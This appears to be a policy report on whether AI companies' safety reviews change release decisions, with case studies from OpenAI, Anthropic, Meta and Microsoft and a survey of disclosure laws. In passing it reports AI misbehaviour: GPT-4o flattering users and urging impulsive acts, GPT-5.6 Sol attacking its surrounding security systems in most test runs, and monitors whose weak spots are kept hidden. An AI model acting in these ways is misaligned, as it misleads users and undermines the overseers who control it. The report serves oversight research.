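| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out help with weapons | Filters and tighter security | Safeguards added | Work already under way |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Biology safeguards | Safeguards added | Work already under way |
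| OpenAI's open-weight model, July–August 2025 | High-risk areas needed more testing | Release about three and a half weeks later | Delayed | A rival's launch, or problems with quality |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Selected organisations only | Access restricted | Computing costs or publicity |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Misuse of a Mythos-class model | A weaker model answers some requests | Safeguards added | Cost of serving a large model |
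| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Advanced capabilities | Government-approved customers first | Access restricted | The White House requested it |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | New safeguards, vetted access to advanced hacking help and a later release | Safeguards added, access restricted, delayed | The Hugging Face incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI held the model back | Delayed, possibly cancelled | A recent incident and political pressure |

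The most common change was added safeguards, in four of the eight cases. Three cases involved restricted access and three involved a delay, with Astra counted in all three categories. These counts are only a rough guide because companies are more likely to announce some kinds of change than others, but they fit OpenAI's stated preference for targeted, non-disruptive measures.

The delays have also been short. OpenAI's open-weight model came out 25 days after its July postponement, and Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement. By comparison, among new drugs that the FDA approved after a negative committee vote, the median wait for approval was 700 days. AI companies can retrain a model or add a filter much faster than a drug company can run a new trial, so a short delay doesn't mean that a review had little effect. But the effect is easy to miss, because a launch can slip by three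 weeks for many reasons.

None of the eight cases is clearly a cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but whether it counts depends on how much of it went into GPT-6.2. Companies may also have cancelled other models without disclosing it, particularly models they had never announced.

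## Releases that went ahead over concerns, without full review or under revised rules

Executives can launch a model over their reviewers' doubts, launch it before the reviewers have finished, or change the rules so the reviewers no longer have grounds to object. Companies seldom announce any of this. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, old versions of company policies, and one unusually frank post by OpenAI.

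### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's checks before the launch. Automated tests measured how useful the model was and how it behaved. Expert testers talked to it in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version.

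The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it after the trial users responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was following the metrics over the testers' judgment.

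This is the clearest public example of a company releasing a model despite doubts among its own testers, but OpenAI did not clearly override its review. It says that some testers felt uneasy about the model, but not that they recommended against the launch. The automated tests and the user trial were part of the same review as the testers' assessments, so OpenAI followed one part and discounted another. Someone required to combine all the results into one recommendation might well have recommended the launch, and the case would then count as agreement between the review and the decision.

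The user trial was also a poor check for this problem. One of OpenAI's training changes was to reward the model partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number might suggest.

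On the outcome scale, the release was "unchanged" because the update went out as planned. But its failure affected later reviews. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited the model's behaviour and its researchers' concerns, which is consistent with the second promise. But that was almost 17 months later, and OpenAI's models had caused serious incidents in the meantime, so the promise may have had little to do with the decision.

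OpenAI had not planned to announce the GPT-4o update prominently, because it expected the change to be subtle. If the model had been only a little too flattering, the public would probably never have heard about the testers' doubts. Other releases may well have gone ahead over similar doubts without anything going wrong. Those cases would be just as useful for measuring how much reviews influence releases, but companies have little reason to write about them.

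### Meta's chatbots for minors

According to internal Meta documents that the state of New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against the company, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Reuters reported on the documents in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state alleges that Meta "rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff" (quoted in Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*).

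Zuckerberg seems to have shared part of the concern. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, which one employee said staff had "pushed hard" for. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Because the state is suing Meta, it has reason to quote the messages that help its case, and the full correspondence might give a different impression.

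This dispute was about a consumer product, so it is weak evidence about how Meta handles a review of a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. But staff asked for limits on who could use a model and with what safeguards, which are parts of a release decision. If the state's account is right, the chief executive accepted one limit and refused another, which a tally that allowed only "followed" or "overruled" would not show.

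### GPT-4 in India

A review can also fail because a company doesn't wait for it. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that the board reviewed models before their first release or their use in other products. Microsoft also said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 to the public in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave evidence about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported in May 2026. Campbell said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

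The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the India tests had used GPT-4.

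Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be accurate, because the safety board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the India test and before the wider launch. Someone compiling an agreement rate would then find a review, a clearance and a release, and count the case as agreement. They would notice the problem only by comparing the date of the review with the date when members of the public first used the model.

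The arrangement had an obvious weakness because Microsoft had both the model and a search engine to put it in, and a joint board can bind a partner only if that partner is willing to wait. The same problem could arise today when one company builds a model and another sells it, because the builder's reviewers may have no say over the seller's launch.

A second allegation, which concerns OpenAI alone, comes from Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer. She said in a deposition that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. This is one person's account of a private conversation, and Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers. It is also unclear whether the board eventually reviewed the model.

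Both episodes are several years old. The Safety Advisory Group now decides unclear cases, so a remark about the lawyers' opinion should no longer be enough to exempt a model from review. However, the chief executive can still decide without the group.

### Late tests and missing reports

Companies and outsiders also disagree about which models need a published review. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI may have tested the model thoroughly without publishing the results. But OpenAI, which sells the model, also decided whether it counted as a frontier model and therefore whether it needed a report.

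Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that several companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. Others had published their reports late, sometimes months after the release. A late publication date doesn't show whether the company finished its review before the launch and took a while to write it up, or launched the model while the tests were still running. The dates of the individual tests could show which happened.

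In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the deadline under its first policy, which called for tests every three months. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having the model reason step by step before it answers. This was probably the more serious lapse, because it could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

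The company deserves some credit for publishing this list of its own failures, which few outsiders could have compiled. It said that none of them had posed more than a minimal risk, and that the three extra days had produced better tests. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushing future tests. That may have been sensible, but the tests that missed the old deadline would have met the new one with almost three months to spare.

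Outside testers can also run late, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. Their tests are separate from the company's own review but can supply evidence its reviewers need. Results that arrive after the launch can affect only what happens afterward.

### How a new rule can remove a disagreement

If a company's policy requires four protections for a dangerous model and a new model has only three, the reviewers will have to object, and the executives will have to delay the launch or overrule them. But if the company deletes the fourth requirement a week before the launch, the reviewers will find that the model meets the policy and recommend its release, and the company will release it on time.

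The model has the same three protections it had a week earlier, when releasing it would have meant an override. Now the reviewers and the executives agree, an auditor finds no breach of the policy, and the outcome is "unchanged".

The company may have had a good reason for the change. Perhaps the fourth protection didn't work, and the reviewers themselves proposed dropping it. A better rule should replace a worse one, even at an awkward time. But the important decision is now the policy change, and an outsider can't assess it from an agreement rate or a check on whether the company followed its rules, because both cover only the release.

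A vague rule can have the same effect without being changed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but sets no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the document clearer than its predecessor but says its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If almost any set of safeguards could count as sufficient, executives will rarely need to break the rule to release a model.

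### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

A revised version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote about which attackers AI Safety Level 3 security had to stop from stealing a model.

Before the 14 May revision, the footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic could then meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model for money.

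Anthropic described this as a minor revision. The standard already left out the most dangerous insiders, and an employee who needs access to a model for work is very hard to stop. But the timing makes the change more important than its length suggests. The new footnote made no difference to Opus 4 if Anthropic's security could already stop sophisticated insiders. Otherwise, Opus 4 would have fallen short of the old standard and met the revised one without any improvement in security.

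A researcher cannot tell from the two versions of the policy which of these happened, and would need Anthropic's own assessment of its security from before 14 May. Opus 4 still belongs under "safeguards added" because it had stronger protections than earlier models. But its compliance does not show that the safety finding led to every protection the policy required at the start of May.

### OpenAI's rules about risk and rivals

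OpenAI had revised its own framework a month earlier, on 15 April 2025. According to Goldman and Kahn, the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version allowed the release of a model with High capability if its safeguards were good enough. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. The change may have had less practical effect than it suggests, because a model with dangerous abilities can still present a modest risk once it has strong safeguards.

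The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covered. OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people on a large scale. Instead, it would ban political campaigning in its terms of use and watch for violations. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

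Experts disagreed about this change. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before a release. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

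Once a company removes a danger from its framework, reviewers have much less reason to object to it. Manipulation returned in May 2026 as a category in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework. A lack of objections about manipulation while it was excluded is not evidence that the models were harmless in that respect, or that executives had accepted the reviewers' advice.

The most contentious clause in the 2025 revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's highly capable model with weak safeguards would make the world more dangerous, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce the danger. For example, if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter at OpenAI mostly inconveniences honest customers.

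Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in response to the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause they described only lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires, on conditions that include keeping them stronger than the rival's and announcing the change.

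Those conditions meet some of the criticism but not all of it. If every company adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI also promises not to use the clause if doing so would meaningfully increase the overall risk, which ought to prevent this. But each company would judge its own effect on that risk, and one company's small reduction in safeguards might look harmless even if five companies' reductions together were not.

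Rivals can also affect a release less visibly. When deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's release might therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as part of its ordinary judgement. OpenAI has to announce a formal adjustment of its requirements, but it is less clear whether the company would have to announce a judgement like this. To outsiders, the case would look like any other in which the group and the chief executive agreed.

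### Anthropic ends its unilateral commitments

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the company's original promise to pause with commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

Part of the case for this is a collective-action argument. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the dangerous models will arrive anyway, and the company that stopped will have less money, less influence and fewer good researchers to help make them safer. It would be better for everyone to stop together, but one company's promise can't bring that about.

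The thresholds had also turned out to be hard to apply. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that it had not, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model.

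A threshold that looks precise can still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that would compress two years of progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI itself improved, not doubling researchers' productivity, though readers could have taken it either way. It said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but the choice could matter for a borderline model. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to double the rate of progress. A model could therefore double researchers' productivity without crossing the threshold as Anthropic defines it.

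An obvious objection to the February change is that a promise to stop is most valuable when competitors are moving ahead, because that is when a company will be most tempted to continue. If the promise lapses then, it restrains the company mainly when it would have been careful anyway. Bogen made a related complaint about OpenAI's framework in 2025, saying it would be troubling if companies gave certain risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be getting close to posing them.

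The strength of this objection depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise to pause. The February revision removed a real constraint if Anthropic would have paused, but if it would have rewritten the policy as soon as a pause became expensive, the promise did little to constrain it, and the new version at least describes its intentions more accurately. The text of the two policies doesn't show which it would have done, and Anthropic replaced the commitment before it had to pause under it.

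The revision changes what an outsider can measure. Under the first policy, Anthropic would have clearly been in breach if it had continued after a model crossed a threshold without the required protections. Fewer actions would clearly breach the current policy, so the absence of breaches means less. However, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a list of dated safety goals, which contain more evidence than the old policy required. It has also clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it. Such a pause would be better evidence that somebody's judgement had changed the plan, because a fixed rule could no longer explain it.

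### Astra and the rule to halt development

In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of models at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not defined that standard in the framework because it expected to update the document before any model reached the threshold.

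OpenAI stopped much of its work on Astra, but said on 18 August that some training and testing already met its new security requirements and was continuing. In its 1 September post, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release under its framework, which it had not yet revised.

Whether this complied with the instruction to halt depends on how one reads the instruction. OpenAI could argue that it did not apply until the company had confirmed that Astra was Critical. It could also argue that it had specified the necessary standard by then, since the September post required safeguards to stop criminals from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. As evidence on the model's own actions, OpenAI reported a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried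 this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

A stricter reader could argue that OpenAI should have set the standard in a revised framework before measuring any model against it. Otherwise, a company could define the standard as whatever safeguards it already had. The framework does not specify where the standard had to appear or who had to approve it, so neither reading is clearly wrong. OpenAI may also have written a detailed standard internally in August and applied it faithfully.

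OpenAI seems to have had reasons for rewriting the framework other than escaping it. Axios reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. It was built mainly around releases, whereas the Hugging Face incident involved models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and it had already made some rules stricter. Before the incident, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

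OpenAI's safety practices have so far changed faster than its written policy. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the company's safeguards from research through to release. Finding out which rules applied to a particular model in late 2026 therefore requires reading a series of posts alongside a framework from April 2025.

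OpenAI has already judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, so the revised framework will probably describe a Critical standard that they meet. A reader who compares Astra with that document may conclude that the model complied from the start, but the April 2025 version shows that OpenAI had planned to write the standard first.

### Comparing dated versions

An outsider can check whether a release depended on revised rules by scoring it against two versions of the policy, the one in force on the release date and the one in force at a fixed earlier date, such as six months before. If the release meets both, the revisions did not affect whether it complied. If it meets only the newer version, the outsider has found a decision that an agreement rate would miss, and can ask why the company changed the policy.

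| Revision | Date | What happened around the same time | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests its models every six months instead of every three | October 2024 | Its latest tests had been three days late | Whether later tests would have met the old deadline |
| OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | April 2025 | Other parts of the framework also changed | Whether later models would have raised concerns under the old category |
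| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later | Whether the model's security met the previous version |
| Anthropic ends its unilateral commitment to pause | 24 February 2026 | It had narrowly cleared Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier | Whether a later model would have triggered a pause |
| Anthropic revises its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5 came out two weeks later | Whether the model falls on the same side of both thresholds |
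| OpenAI plans to revise its framework | Announced August 2026 | Astra came out under the April 2025 version | Whether the release met the instruction to halt development |

Anthropic makes this comparison fairly easy by listing on its website eight versions of its policy, from September 2023 to May 2026, with the date each took effect. For four of them it also provides a marked-up copy showing every change. Version 3.0, the largest revision, has no such copy on the list, so readers have to compare it with its predecessor themselves. A summary of changes can't replace the full text, because the company decides which changes to mention and what to call them.

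The timing of a policy revision proves little by itself. If a company released a major model every 60 days and revised its policy on random dates, nearly a quarter of the revisions would fall in the two weeks before a release. Anthropic's May 2026 change could easily be a coincidence, and the company says it made the change to track the danger more closely. A marked-up copy of the policy is more useful than the date because it can show whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross.

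The older version of a company's rules may also be the worse standard, because it may contain a mistake that the company was right to correct or lack a protection that nobody had thought of yet. OpenAI, for example, revised its rules to let behaviour problems block a launch, and judging a 2026 model by the earlier rules would hide that improvement. A revision is most suspicious when a company relaxes a requirement after its own tests have shown that a particular model would fail it. Establishing this requires the dates of both the test results and the policies, and companies rarely publish both.

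## What outsiders can see of the decision

To work out what a safety review changed, an outsider would want the release plan from before the review, the reviewers' recommendation, any dissent, the final decision and the reasons for it. When a company releases a model, the decision is public and the company usually gives some reasons. The original plan, the recommendation and any dissent are much harder to find. Some of this material does leave the company, but it goes mostly to regulators and outside evaluators who have to keep much of it confidential.

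### System cards and Risk Reports

Most of a system card describes tests and safeguards, and a careful reader can often guess from them what worried the reviewers. System cards cover the release decision much more briefly, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives it only one sentence. OpenAI's card for its 2025 open-weight model is unusual in including the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Each report must describe noteworthy cases where the company's safety practices departed from what the previous report described, so readers can compare what Anthropic said it would do with what it later reports having done.

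The reports must also revisit some internal deployment decisions that Anthropic made between reports. This is the policy's most specific commitment to explain a decision after the fact.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a model that only the company's staff were using on 15 July. Anthropic calls it "Model 2" and considers it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The chapter on misalignment is more than 60 pages long and has about one page on the review that comes before internal deployment. Comments on the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, take up about two pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but most of the chapter is clearly about how dangerous the models are, and little of it is about how the company decides to use them.

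Anthropic does disclose embarrassing lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes several from the August document. For example, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. These admissions make the report more believable, but a company can be candid about its training mistakes without saying who objected to a launch.

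Outsiders have occasionally seen the internal criticism as well. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anyone could therefore compare the report's main argument with informed colleagues' views of it.

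The current policy does not require Anthropic to publish the internal feedback on a Risk Report. METR sometimes sees such feedback. For its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a draft of the internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. If Anthropic published all internal feedback, employees might save their harshest comments for private conversations.

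The annual outside check on Anthropic's compliance is unlikely to help here, because it covers procedure and not outcomes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, and METR's best guess was that this was right.

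Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low regardless of how good the company's review is. METR's agreement is therefore not much evidence that the review made anything safer. METR also may not agree about the next model, which will probably be more capable.

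The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But the details most worth hiding from attackers can also be the ones that make the company look worst, so a reader of the public version may come away too optimistic.

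Jurkovic and colleagues could not have judged whether the risk assessment influenced Anthropic's decisions. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, which covers how much risk the models posed. To measure influence, they would also have needed to know what the executives planned before reading it. The review came out 97 days after the report's assessment date, too late to affect the decision to use the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process.

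METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

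According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

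METR published two more assessments on 5 November, after seeing a large amount of non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The disagreement about the threshold matters more for measuring influence than the agreement about the risk, because Anthropic might have acted differently if it had read the same evidence another way. The disagreement doesn't show why Anthropic read the evidence as it did. Its specialists may have reached that view on their own, or they may have been swayed by knowing which answer would cause less trouble.

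The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement, though the two may refer to different agreements. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

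An earlier METR review seems to have changed a report, but not a release. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It then published an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still found the support inadequate. Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, so the grade for its release is "unchanged", regardless of any improvement to the report.

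Embedded evaluators could in principle learn far more about decisions, because they may be in the building when executives make them, but nobody has clearly asked them to study those decisions. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to assess whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree, how to reduce the risks and whether the redactions are reasonable. It does not ask them to assess whether the report changed a decision. The policy also lets Anthropic send the report to reviewers up to a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, and gives them 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report.

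In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at public release. That makes sense for safety, since a model may do a lot of work inside a company before the public can use it. But such an assessment, like a Risk Report, is hard to tie to a particular release.

Outsiders can check facts about a release decision more easily than claims that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is probably right about safety claims. But an evaluator with access to the right messages could find out whether the reviewers asked for a delay without settling any hard scientific questions.

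### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main US law on these disclosures. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

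The company must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law does not require it to disclose the reviewers' recommendation, their dissent or the plan from before the review.

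SB 53 lets companies redact their publications to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. That information could later come out in court. The clearest evidence about Meta's chatbots came from internal documents in a lawsuit, and the California attorney general can sue a company that breaks SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law only requires companies to keep what they redacted, and if nobody wrote down the dissent, there will be no document to find.

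SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish under it, so it matters which promises that framework contains. Anthropic keeps its California duties in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called that document weaker and said it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break its promise to revisit an internal deployment decision without breaching its California framework, although the law separately prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

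SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. If an employee's work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections are poorly suited to cases where a company overrides its safety reviewers. A chief executive who rejects the reviewers' advice has not necessarily broken any law, and a reviewer who thinks the decision was merely unwise may not have a protected complaint. Engineers and sales staff who saw the launch plan change may not be protected at all.

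New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation or a substantial and specific public danger. Fast incident reports will help outsiders find releases that went wrong, but they won't show whether a reviewer had predicted the problem.

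The European Union asks companies more directly about their decisions. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. For each of their most capable models, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying the risks they accept. The report must also describe how they decided to proceed, including whether input from outsiders, such as independent evaluators, informed the decision.

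That last requirement comes closer than anything in the American laws to covering whether a review had influence. But the regulator gets the company's own account, and the code doesn't specifically require the original launch plan or any dissenting opinions. The company normally submits the report before the model goes on the EU market, though in some circumstances it can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report.

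The public sees much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand information and fine companies, so it could ask for the missing records. People who report breaches of the AI Act have had EU protection since the same date, and the AI Office already had a confidential channel for them. The AI Office may therefore soon know more about how OpenAI and Anthropic make release decisions than any American regulator, but it can't easily share what it learns.

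Anthropic's own policy gives its staff some protection beyond these laws. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to retaliate against those who report possible breaches of the policy. The board gets quarterly updates on those reports. If a complaint proves justified and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

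### Scores for written policies

Researchers and campaigners have tried to grade companies' safety policies. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

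The study also calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks. Such a score can't measure a framework's effect on releases, because a company at 35% could copy the best passages from its rivals' documents and gain 17 points in a week without delaying a model or adding a filter. Its releases might well change if it then followed the new text, but its score would be the same whether or not it did.

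A company can also behave better than its policy requires. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without citing a capability threshold, and a grader who read only the framework would have missed that decision. A company could lose points for admitting that it no longer intends to keep a promise, even if it would have broken the promise anyway.

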